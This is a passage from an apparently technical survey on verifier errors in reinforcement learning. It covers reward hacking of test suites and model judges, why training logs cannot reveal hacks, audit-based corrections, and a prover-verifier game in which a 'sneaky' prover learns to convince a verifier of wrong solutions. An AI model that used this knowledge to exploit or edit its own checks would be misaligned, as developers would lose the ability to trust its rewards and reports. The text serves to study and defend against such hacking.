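These results conflict with the xVerify comparison, where the direct verdict did better, so it is too early to prefer one format in general. The reference judge is also a language model, and model judges share many of their mistakes, so a policy could learn answers that mislead both judges. A high reference score is therefore weaker evidence than a human verdict or a test of the result.

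The agent must also be unable to modify its own checks, because otherwise it can earn full reward for any rollout.

### When hacks crowd out correct work

In many of these cases, the training reward went up while real performance went down. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) works out when this happens. The paper defines a *hack* as any false positive, meaning a wrong rollout that the verifier accepts. It assumes that the verifier never changes and has no false negatives, so every rollout is correct and accepted, a hack, or wrong and rejected.

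Let p be the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, and let q, the *hacked share*, be the share of accepted rollouts that are hacks. The hacked share equals 1 minus the verifier's precision. For each group of rollouts, one direction in weight space raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. Call this direction c for correct rollouts, h for hacks and n for rejected rollouts.

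The derivation starts from the ratio of hacks to correct rollouts. If g is the training update, the logarithm of this ratio changes at the rate

(h − c) · g

The dot is the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. Hacks therefore increase relative to correct work if the update has a larger dot product with h than with c.

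Training raises p, and accepted rollouts are a mixture of correct ones and hacks, so the update is

g = p × [(1 − q)c + qh]

Accepting more rollouts also means rejecting fewer, which gives a second expression for the same update:

g = −(1 − p)n

Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p, multiplying the second by p and adding them gives

g = p(1 − p) × [(c − n) + q(h − c)]

We can now substitute this into the rate of change of the ratio:

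growth of hacks relative to correct work = p(1 − p) × [(h − c) · (c − n) + q × |h − c|²]

Here |h − c| is the length of the difference between the two directions. The hacked share grows if the sum in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term q × |h − c|² the *hack bias*. It arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted rollouts. It is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

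They call the other term, (h − c) · (c − n), *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the features that distinguish correct rollouts from rejected ones are even stronger in hacks. Suppose good date patches differ from rejected ones mainly because they follow the visible tests closely. A patch that just reproduces the tested result may follow those tests even more closely, so learning to write good patches also favours the hack. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning to do correct work discourages hacking.

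In a policy with only three possible responses, one from each group, and a separate adjustable number for each, leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above 50%. Other policies have different thresholds. Moya and colleagues simulated a policy that chooses among 48 responses to each of eight prompts. It had an initial leakage of −1 and a hack bias of 4q, so the threshold at the start was 25%.

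Runs of this simulation from three starting points fit the formula. With an initial hacked share of 10%, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined. At 50%, correctness fell from the start while reward rose.

The 30% case shows that correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows. The share of all rollouts that are correct is p × (1 − q). If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 40%, correct rollouts increase from 42% to 54%. If the hacked share instead rises to 60%, correct rollouts fall to 36%, even though reward increases by the same amount as in the first case.

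Rejected responses can also affect whether hacks take over. In another version of the simulation, the researchers kept the starting values of p and q at two-thirds and 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness soon declined with a leakage of +1 but rose throughout with a leakage of −3. Measuring the FP rate would not have distinguished these cases.

The formula may also explain why the weak test suites did so little harm. If varied wrong programs respond to training in the same way as correct ones, then h equals c and both terms are 0.

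### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, find hacks by examining a training run's logs, even if the logs contain every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient.

Suppose three customers order the same date parser, and the test suite contains no dates from 1900. The first customer wants the ordinary calendar, in which 1900 was not a leap year. The second wants to match old spreadsheet software that treats 1900 as a leap year. The third has no dates before 1901, so either calendar works. The policy writes some patches that use the ordinary calendar and some that match the spreadsheet software, and both pass the tests.

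With the same starting policy and random choices, training produces identical logs for all three customers. That leads to three limits:

- **Detection.** The first customer's accepted patches include hacks, but the third customer's don't. An alarm based only on the logs must go off for both or for neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identification.** Even if the developer knows that some accepted patches are wrong, any guess about a particular patch that is right for the first customer is wrong for the second. For at least one of them, the chance of a mistake is 50% or more.
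- **Safe reduction.** An update that makes one kind of patch less likely removes hacks for one customer and correct work for the other. No rule based only on the logs can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct work for both.

A KL penalty has the same limitation. It restricts how far hacks can spread, but it uses no information about which patches are correct.

These limits rule out guarantees, but a monitor can still succeed on particular tasks. A person who knows which calendar the customer uses can spot the wrong patches by reading them, because that knowledge rules out the other possibilities. A sudden jump in reward, like the one near step 450 in the mathematics experiment, is a good reason to investigate. But a real improvement could cause the same jump, and distinguishing it from an exploit requires an outside check.

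The proof still applies to a ladder with more stages if none of them is trustworthy, because the whole ladder is equivalent to a single verifier that accepts some rollouts and rejects others. We can't tell from the ladder's own records which of its final acceptances are wrong. At least one check must provide independent information about correctness.

### Correcting the update with audits

In an audit, a trusted reviewer checks accepted rollouts. If the reviewer finds that one is wrong, the training algorithm can subtract from its update the direction that makes such hacks more likely. The ordinary update makes both correct rollouts and hacks more likely, so subtracting the full hack direction once leaves exactly the update that an accurate verifier would give.

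Moya and colleagues estimate the hack direction from a random sample, so reviewers don't have to check every accepted rollout. If reviewers audit a quarter of the accepted rollouts, each hack they find counts four times. On average, this gives the same direction as auditing everything, as long as every accepted rollout could be selected. A ladder that saves money by escalating only uncertain rollouts doesn't meet this condition unless it also audits some of the confident ones.

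The subtraction may suppress correct rollouts along with hacks, because both depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues therefore propose a *projected* correction, which removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. This leaves acceptance growth unaffected, so if the verifier has no false negatives, any probability that the correction takes from hacks must go to correct rollouts.

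If the audits cover every hack that the policy might produce and the correction stays strong enough, the hacked share after time t is at most

e^(−kt) × starting share + (D / 4k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the strength of the correction and D is the maximum pressure towards hacks from the verifier's reward. The effect of the starting share of hacks fades, but constant pressure can keep the share above zero. If D is 0.4 and k is 2, the bound settles at 5%.

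Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a given rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with five random seeds. The table shows average results on new problems.

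| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audit correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Audit correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

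Acceptance ended at about 99% in every trained condition, so a policy that was almost always wrong earned about the same reward as the others, which were almost always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses gave nearly the full benefit of auditing them all. At that rate, the projected version needed an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 when it audited everything.

The projection helped earlier in training but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, correctness on separate test problems was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% with the simpler correction. With full auditing, the simpler correction finished slightly ahead, so most of the benefit came from the audit labels.

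Auditing was easy in this experiment because hacks made up more than half of the accepted responses at the start, so even a small sample contained many of them. The trick that appears in one of every 1,000 rollouts on the date bug would be harder to find. If it didn't spread, auditing 1% of acceptances over 40,000 rollouts would find it 0.4 times on average. Auditing 25% would find it about ten times, but if half of the rollouts are accepted, that means 5,000 reviews, costing $50,000. Low audit rates also make the estimate noisy, since at 1% each hack that reviewers find has to count 100 times.

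### If the verifier changes or rejects correct work

The analysis depends on a fixed verifier, but developers often add tests or retrain a judge on the exploits it missed. If a new test covers 1900, some patches move from accepted to rejected, although the policy hasn't changed. As a result, p, q and the directions in the growth formula change abruptly. The formula can still describe the next update, but a forecast made with the old verifier no longer applies. Changing the mix of training tasks has a similar effect.

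The assumption of no false negatives, meaning that the verifier never rejects correct work, fails even more often for both answer matchers and test suites. Fewer hacks at the same acceptance rate then no longer guarantee more correct work.

Suppose the verifier accepts 60 of 100 rollouts, of which 30 are correct and 30 are hacks, and rejects another 20 that are correct. Training then raises the accepted correct rollouts to 45, cuts the hacks to 15 and reduces the rejected correct rollouts to zero. Acceptance is still 60% and the number of hacks has halved, but the total number of correct rollouts has fallen from 50 to 45. Whether this reflects a loss of ability depends on what the rejected rollouts were. Egashira and colleagues' policies mostly changed the form of their answers and kept their skill, but an agent that stopped making a valid kind of repair might lose something useful.

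If the verifier can also produce false negatives, the growth formula still describes competition between hacks and correct rollouts among those it accepts. The limits of the training record also remain, because false negatives only add to what the developer doesn't know. But auditing only accepted rollouts can't measure how much correct work the verifier rejects, so the developer also needs appeals or audits of rejections.

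The correction also depends on accurate audit labels. If an engineer misses the 1900 mistake and marks the patch correct, that patch adds nothing to the correction, and the verifier's reward keeps reinforcing it.

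## How verifier errors change during training

A verifier's false-positive (FP) rate depends on both the verifier and the policy, because the policy generates the wrong rollouts over which the rate is measured. The rate can therefore change during training even if the verifier doesn't.

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at calendar bugs like the one in the date parser. Early in training, 200 of the patches are correct, 640 crash, and 160 run but give a wrong result for some rare date. The tests reject every patch that crashes, but they accept 60% of the patches with rare-date mistakes because many of the test suites don't include such a date. The tests therefore accept 96 of the 800 wrong patches, an FP rate of 12%. Later in training, the policy avoids nearly all the crashes, so 825 patches are correct, 15 crash, and 160 have a rare-date mistake. The tests again accept 96 wrong patches,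 but only 175 patches are now wrong, so the FP rate is 55%.

For any verifier, the rate is a sum over kinds of mistake:

FP rate = sum of (share of wrong rollouts with the mistake × chance that the verifier accepts it)

The chances of acceptance belong to the verifier, and the shares belong to the policy.

In this example, the higher FP rate accompanies good progress, since the proportion of accepted patches that are wrong falls from 32% to 10%. A rising rate is much worse news when accuracy stands still. The share of rollouts that earn reward is

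acceptance = accuracy × (1 − FN rate) + (1 − accuracy) × FP rate

If the FP rate rises from 0.12 to 0.55 while accuracy stays at 60% and there are no false negatives, acceptance rises from 0.65 to 0.82 and J falls from 0.88 to 0.45. The reward curve climbs by 17 points although the policy solves no more tasks. A developer who assumed that the FP rate was still 12% would conclude that accuracy had reached about 80%. Acceptance depends on accuracy and both error rates, so the developer can't tell from the training record which of them changed.

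### Four sources of change

Error rates can also change because the developer changes the verifier, the escalation rules or the tasks. Each possible cause needs its own comparison, with everything else held fixed.

| What changes | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Wrong patches stop crashing and fail only on rare dates | Old and new rollouts on the same tasks, scored by the same version |
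| The verifier version | A new test covers 1900 | The same rollouts, scored by both versions |
| The escalation thresholds | Fewer uncertain patches reach an engineer | The same rollouts and judge scores, under both sets of thresholds |
| The task mix | Training moves from simple dates to time zones | Error rates within each kind of task |

New escalation thresholds create a new version of the ladder without changing any individual check, so a developer who tests each stage separately won't detect the difference. In the earlier cost example, engineers reviewed the 20% of patches that the judge scored 0.45, and the ladder's FP rate was 2.5%. If the developer lowers the upper threshold below 0.45 to save the $80,000 spent on that review, the ladder accepts those patches unreviewed and its FP rate rises to about 21%. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius-Fleet, a system for supervising fleets of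 robots that deliberately relaxes its thresholds for human intervention as the robots' policies improve. This saves labour if the remaining failures are as easy to predict as the old ones.

The clearest example of a changing task mix is *RLVE*, whose environments generate harder problems as the policy improves. Each environment has a range of difficulty levels. In a sorting task, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at the lowest level, and the generator draws each new problem at random from the current range. Once the policy has made enough attempts at the top level, the program checks its accuracy there and raises the top level by one if the accuracy is at least 90%. The program resets its counts of attempts and correct answers after every check, and it drops the easiest levels when the range becomes too wide.

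The method keeps problems at a useful difficulty. With a fixed, low difficulty range, the policy mastered every problem and learning stalled. A very wide fixed range left most problems too easy or too hard. With adaptive difficulty, joint training on 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training added 0.49 points and took more than three times the computation.

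Adaptive difficulty also makes the training reward hard to interpret, because a policy can improve steadily while its success rate stays about the same. After 400 steps on 256 environments, the top difficulty level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so equal success rates in two environments could reflect very different skills. The researchers therefore measured progress on 2,500 fixed problems from 50 environments not used in training.

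A shift towards harder tasks can also change a verifier's error rates. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge solutions without a reference answer, and found that the judges rejected correct solutions far more often when the problems were hard. Gupta and Joshi give the false-negative rate as 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. At those rates, the overall false-negative rate is about 5% if a tenth of the correct solutions come from the hardest quarter and the rest from the easiest, and about 25% if half come from each. Zhou and colleagues trace part of the effect to judges that solve the problem themselves and get it wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the false negatives contained such a mistake.

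*RLVE* uses programs to check answers, so it should largely avoid this problem. With a less reliable verifier, the errors would also distort the curriculum. If the verifier accepted all correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, a policy would reach the 90% acceptance needed to move up a level when only 78% of its answers were correct. If the verifier rejected 15% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, acceptance could never pass 85%, and the difficulty would never rise.

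### The blind spot in a cascade

In August 2026, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* measured how a verifier's errors vary in a cascade. In a cascade, a cheap "student" model answers every question, a verifier decides which answers to keep, and a stronger "teacher" model replaces the rejected ones. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from the harder levels of MATH. The verifier was a language model that could not see the reference answers, which the researchers used only to measure its mistakes.

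The first experiment used a fixed verifier, gpt-4o-mini, and varied the size of the student, a Qwen2.5 model. The verifier accepted 12% of the 0.5-billion-parameter student's wrong answers (95% interval 8% to 17%) and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter student's (44% to 66%). From 7 billion parameters upwards, the differences between students were within the noise.

This experiment compares separate models and involves no training, so it does not show that one policy's FP rate would rise in the same way during training. The study attributes the rise to subtler mistakes by stronger students, but part of it could come from a change in which questions the students got wrong. A large student fails mostly on the hardest questions, which the verifier may also be unable to solve, while a small one fails on many easy questions too.

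Replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-4.1 as the verifier reduced the errors but raised the cost. On the harder MATH problems, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter student's wrong answers, whereas gpt-4.1 accepted about 5%. But gpt-4.1 escalated 46% of all answers to the teacher, although only 39% were wrong. The wrong answers it escalated must have made up about 37% of all answers, so the other 9% were correct, which gives an FN rate of roughly 15%. Each correct answer it rejected led to an unnecessary call to the teacher.

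The study then trained the 7-billion-parameter student for several rounds on the teacher's replacements for the student's rejected GSM8K answers. This training harmed the student, but the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% throughout. The true error rate among the answers delivered to users ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate for a student left untrained stayed near 13%.

The verifier has already accepted every student answer that reaches the user, so when it checks the delivered answers again, it can reject only the teacher's replacements. An ordinary training dashboard has the same defect if it calculates accuracy from the verdicts that supply the reward.

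Each training run used a single random seed, so the exact path from 14% to 32% might not recur with another seed. The gap between 3% and 14% or more is too wide to be explained by the choice of seed. The runs also used supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers, whereas most work on verifier ladders uses reinforcement learning.

### A proposed error floor

The study also includes a theory of where such a loop would settle if it did improve the student. It divides the student's mistakes into those the verifier detects and those it accepts. Let q be the share of answers that are wrong at the start, and β the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts (its false-positive rate). Undetected mistakes then make up q × β of all answers, and detected ones q × (1 − β).

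Only detected mistakes lead to corrections. Suppose each round of training removes a fixed fraction of them, and that for every point removed, the undetected mistakes also fall by γ points, because the student becomes more capable in general. Repeated rounds eliminate the detected mistakes. The rounds' reductions add up to the full starting amount, so the remaining error is

error floor = q × β − γ × q × (1 − β)

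If learning never spills over, γ is 0 and the floor is q × β. The 96 accepted patches in the example above are such a floor. At the start, 80% of patches were wrong and the tests accepted 12% of those, or 9.6% of all patches. Training on the crashes did not change that share.

No real student improved in the study's training runs, so the researchers could test the floor only in a simulation. A simple classifier learned to sort points into ten classes, while a verifier approved anything the classifier proposed in one region of the input space. The table shows averages over 20 seeds after eight rounds.

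| Training data for the classifier | True error delivered | Error estimated by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Corrections of rejected answers | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Those corrections, plus its own accepted answers | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| Corrections of every error, with a perfect verifier | 0% | 0% |

At the start, q was 0.438 and β was 0.764, so the floor without spillover would be 33.4%. The drop to 24.9% implies a γ of about 0.83. Using four verifiers with separate blind regions lowered the floor to about 14% but required four times as many verifier calls. Auditing a random 40% of answers lowered it only to 22%, because most of the audited answers were in areas where the verifier was already reliable.

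The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but its design almost guarantees a persistent error, because the approved region never produces a correction. The simulation also keeps the blind region fixed, whereas a real judge's blind spots depend on what the model writes.

In reinforcement learning, undetected mistakes can grow beyond their starting share, so the word "floor" may be too optimistic. GRPO gives accepted mistakes a positive advantage, which makes it closer to the third row of the table than to the second. Undetected mistakes did grow in the runs where policies learned to exploit a judge.

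### Drift across models and within a run

Zhou and colleagues found an even larger difference in error rates between models. They had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Its FP rate was therefore 32% on Llama's solutions and 83% on Qwen3's, where J can't be higher than 0.17.

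Their design controls for the task mix better than the cascade study does, because they compared the models only on problems that every model had solved incorrectly. They suggest that the pattern arises because weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while a strong model may make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. The judge and the stronger solver here are both Qwen models, so they may miss some of the same errors, but the trend held for nearly all the judges.

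Like the cascade study, this study compares different models rather than steps of a training run. Its judges also had no reference answer to compare results with, which made their job harder. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in reference-based checkers as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a verifier's errors within a single training run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training iterations, they identified the criteria that the judge now credited but had rejected at the previous checkpoint, and had a panel of three stronger models from different companies review the same answers. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the first measurement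 and 65% by the end, weighted by the criteria's importance.

This percentage is a share of all newly credited criteria, including those the answer really meets, so it is not an FP rate and can grow even if the judge makes no more mistakes. With 61 genuine new credits and 39 wrong ones, the share is 39%. If the genuine ones fall to 21 because little remains to be learned, the same 39 wrong ones make up 65%. However, Mahmoud and colleagues report that wrong credits did accumulate over training, and results on an outside benchmark also suggest a problem. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

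A stronger judge largely prevented the drift. When gpt-oss-120b supplied the reward, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new medical credits, with no upward trend, and HealthBench scores kept improving. On science questions, the rejected share rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge but stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. The weak judge's drift was similar when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes throughout training, such as giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

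Two other studies of rubric rewards found similar results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge from the training judge's model family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. Before training, this happened on about a quarter of a set of physician criteria, and afterwards on nearly half. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench's hardest questions with both its training judge and a stronger one. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. If the training judge were only lenient by a constant amount, the two scores would not move in opposite directions.

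When the policy supplies its own reference answers, the verifier changes with every update. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded agreement with the majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

The false positives in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not grow during training, so not every verifier drifts. The policies were small and wrote short programs, and the tests ran the code, so a more persuasive answer earned no extra reward. The rubric judges had to decide whether a long text met a loosely worded requirement, which gives a policy many more ways to earn undeserved credit. Current evidence therefore supports expecting drift from weak model judges, and measuring it in test suites before assuming either way.

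### What a new version does to the optimiser

A developer who finds such drift will probably change the verifier, but the change can disturb training even if the new version is better in every respect.

If the verifier changes in the middle of a batch, two versions can easily score rollouts from the same group, because agents take different amounts of time to finish. Suppose all eight patches for the date bug contain the 1900 mistake, which the old tests accept and the new ones reject. If either version scores the whole group, the rewards are equal and the group contributes no gradient. If each scores four patches, the accepted ones get an advantage of 1 and the rejected ones −1, although all eight are equally wrong. The quick rollouts probably finished before the switch, so the update also rewards speed.

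The remedy is to choose a verifier version when a group starts and keep it until every rollout has a score, or else to regrade the whole group. The argument for this rule is arithmetic and needs no experiment. Yang and colleagues follow the rule in their method, which randomly omits some criteria at each training step. They score all 16 rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable.

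Their results provide evidence that a reward can change between steps without ruining training. With about half of the criteria left out at a time, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 97.6% on the full training rubrics, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary method. On new questions, its score from the stronger judge was about 2 points higher than the ordinary method's in medicine and 7 points higher in science. But random selections from one list favour the same behaviour on average, while a new verifier version can permanently change which behaviour earns reward. The experiment therefore supports frequent small variations more than an abrupt switch.

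### Outdated value estimates

When a stricter verifier replaces an earlier one, the learned estimate of expected reward in PPO and similar algorithms still reflects the earlier verifier. If the acceptance rate falls from 0.82 to 0.65, an estimate that matched the old rate is 0.17 too high, and the average rollout gets a negative advantage even though the policy is no worse than before.

If every action in a rollout received the same error, it would cancel out over many samples and only add noise. But PPO usually gives less weight to surprises that come many steps later, and then the error no longer cancels. If the weight falls by 5% per step, submitting the patch now brings the full penalty of 0.17, while submitting it ten steps later reduces the penalty for the current action to about 0.10. Until the estimate catches up, the policy has an incentive to delay submission. A more lenient verifier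 would encourage early submission.

A developer can avoid this by pausing policy updates, regrading a sample of recent rollouts and training the value estimate on the new scores before resuming. This remedy is inferred from how the algorithm works. The training on broken websites described earlier shows that a wrong estimate can do harm, but impossible tasks caused the error there, not a change of verifier. GRPO avoids the problem because it calculates a new mean for every group.

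Other running statistics go out of date in the same way. An environment like those in *RLVE* should restart its counters when the verifier changes, because they would otherwise mix verdicts from two versions. A moving average of the verifier's false negative rate should restart too.

### Stored rollouts with old scores

Some training systems store rollouts and train on them more than once. If a stored patch exploited the missing 1900 test, its recorded reward stays 1 even after the developer adds the test. Each reuse then reinforces a trick that the current verifier would reject.

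Regrading replaces the old score with one from the new version of the verifier. The developer then has to recalculate the advantages of the whole group, since changing one reward changes the mean used for all eight patches. If the new version only adds a test that every patch must pass, the developer needs to regrade only the accepted patches, because the rejected ones will still fail. If the new version is more lenient, only the rejected patches need regrading.

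Wan and colleagues give a precedent from robotics, PEBBLE, which learns a reward model from human preferences and relabels its stored experience whenever that model changes. Relabelling reduces the number of human labels PEBBLE needs, but so does a separate pre-training phase, so the total saving doesn't measure what relabelling contributes alone. For language-model agents, the case for regrading is strong reasoning supported by established practice in robotics.

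Regrading a rollout takes as much work as grading it the first time, which is little for a model judge and a lot for an engineer. It also requires the right evidence. A saved patch is enough to run a new test, but a new check of a phone's settings requires the phone's final state, which a transcript may not contain. Restoring that state can be difficult. AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* gives the example of a process that keeps running after a reset and alters the restored files. If the developer can't reconstruct the evidence, the safe choice is to discard the rollout or run the task again.

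Regrading corrects only the score. The rollout still comes from an older policy, and the training algorithm has to account for that separately.

### Reward curves that no longer compare

Changing the verifier version during training creates a break in the reward curve. Suppose the old version accepts 82% of rollouts at step 500, and the developer switches to a stricter one. At step 600 the new version accepts 70%, so the policy appears to have lost 12 points. Regrading the step-500 rollouts with the new version gives 65%. The stricter verifier therefore lowered the reward by 17 points, and the change in rollouts between the two steps raised it by 5.

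Even those 5 points may include new false positives. To find out, the developer needs a fixed set of tasks and a fixed check that never contribute to the reward. *RLVE* uses 2,500 held-out problems this way while its task mix changes. To check a model judge, Yang and colleagues ran a stronger judge every 20 steps. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which made it too expensive to use on every rollout.

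Experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues directly support this remedy. In both, the outside check revealed a decline that the training reward did not show, early enough for a developer to keep a better checkpoint. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also report the exact verifier version and its false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

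Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the grading criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became once the criteria were removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In four runs, it followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that. Four runs with one method can't show that the warning sign works in general, and it provides no independent information about whether an answer is correct.

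Using a frozen verifier for measurement removes the effect of version changes, but its false-positive rate still depends on the policy. A verifier that was accurate on answers from step 0 may be much less accurate on answers from step 600, so people need to recheck a sample of its verdicts as training continues.

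## Updating the verifier while the agent trains

A developer who rechecks the verifier's verdicts during training gets trusted labels for recent rollouts and can retrain the verifier on them. For example, if engineers find that the model judge keeps approving date patches with the 1900 mistake, the developer can fine-tune the judge on those patches and use the new version in the ladder.

Cui and colleagues, who developed the step-reward method PRIME in 2025, found that a process reward model trained in advance loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds (cited in Gupta and Joshi). But retraining can also make a verifier worse, depending on where the new labels come from. A frozen judge that misses the 1900 mistake will keep missing it, while one retrained on its own verdicts may start to miss other mistakes too.

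### Known answers and alternating rounds

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a policy and a verifier on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They wanted the solutions to be easy to check as well as correct. The policy, called the prover, was prompted to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convinced it.

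Each round had two phases:

1. A new verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover returned to its original weights and trained against the new verifier, playing each role half of the time.

The examples included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover, so the verifier couldn't do well just by recognising which prover had written a solution. Keeping earlier provers' solutions in the mixture should also prevent a new verifier from missing the tricks those provers used. The verifier and the prover trained on separate halves of the problems.

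Kirchner and colleagues subtracted the batch average from the verifier's score to get a value v. A solution with a positive v earned a reward of v if its correctness matched the role and −v if it didn't. All other solutions earned −1. A convincing wrong answer in the helpful role was therefore penalized, because the answer key determined whether its reward was v or −v. A reward based only on the verifier's score lacks this protection.

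In a separate test, the researchers trained new provers after each round solely to defeat the verifier, including one whose only reward was the verifier's score. Verifiers from later rounds generally took more training to defeat. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the first. When it had a thousandth, two of them kept succeeding until the last of the five rounds.

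A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Later verifiers were also not consistently harder to defeat when the reward gave priority to matching the assigned role over convincing the verifier. The two roles may have developed separate writing styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

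Human judgments, which were not used in training, provided a further check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's later solutions more accurately than its earlier ones. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a policy trained only for correct answers, so this experiment gives no reason to add a learned verifier if a developer has an answer key and cares only about accuracy.

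### Executing a sample of the agent's programs

Without an answer key, a developer may still be able to run a trusted check on some rollouts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python tasks with GRPO. The reward came from a simple statistical model that predicted a program's test results from features of its text and syntax, without running it. They first fitted this reward model to 1,600 programs they had run.

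Four training runs started from the same policy and differed only in the reward. The first kept the reward model frozen. The second refitted it every 25 steps, using test results from 10% of the programs the policy had written since the last refit. The third refitted it on the same schedule but used labels from a language-model judge. The fourth ran every program and used the test results as the reward. The table gives each run's averages over the last 25 steps and its best average on the tests.

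| Source of reward | Training reward | Reward from tests | Best reward from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The policy trained with the frozen reward model earned the highest training reward but wrote the worst programs, which had shrunk to about 17 tokens. Refitting the reward model on test results prevented most of this damage. Refitting it on the judge's labels helped less, probably because they differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. The judge and the tests labelled the same number of programs on the same schedule, so the comparison is some evidence that accurate labels help beyond frequent updates alone.

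Exploitation can't explain the whole decline in these runs. Even the policy trained directly on the tests finished 33% below its best result. The drop was 40% for the run refitted on test results, 55% for the run refitted on the judge's labels and 90% for the frozen run. Unstable training may have contributed, and the best of many noisy averages tends to be too high, which makes the decline look larger. Each condition had only one run, so the gap between 0.288 and 0.397 could change with another random seed. The gap between 0.063 and 0.397 is much less likely to be due to chance.

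Reddy M and Karmakar found that a reward model's prediction error was not a useful sign of when to order more checks. Across 15 refits, the size of the error had almost no relation to the gap between training reward and test reward, with a rank correlation of 0.06. The checks were tests on short programs, which are easy to run every time, used here in place of a more expensive check such as an engineer's review. A developer trying to save money on such reviews could not have relied on prediction error to decide when to order more.

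### Choosing and using the labels

A developer who can label only a limited number of rollouts can choose them at random or pick the ones the verifier scores highest, where a false positive would do the most harm. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the two by having a verifier select the best program from a pool. On artificial programming tasks, 300 labels for the verifier's top choices improved its selections more than 3,000 random labels did. On human-written Python problems, the advantage disappeared, and with 720 labels each, the random sample gave slightly better results.

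They could not explain the difference. Each artificial problem had its own verifier, whereas a single verifier covered all the Python problems, so labels from a few favoured programs may have distorted its ranking elsewhere. The developer of a ladder usually needs one judge for many tasks, which is closer to the Python case. Including random rollouts in the retraining data would be sensible, and the audits that measure error rates need them anyway.

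How the verifier uses the labels also matters. In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored code without running it, and its scores were off by 0.352 on average by the last round. Adding a list of its earlier mistakes to the prompt increased the error to 0.397. Training a small model on Haiku's scores, features of the code and the test results reduced it to 0.146.

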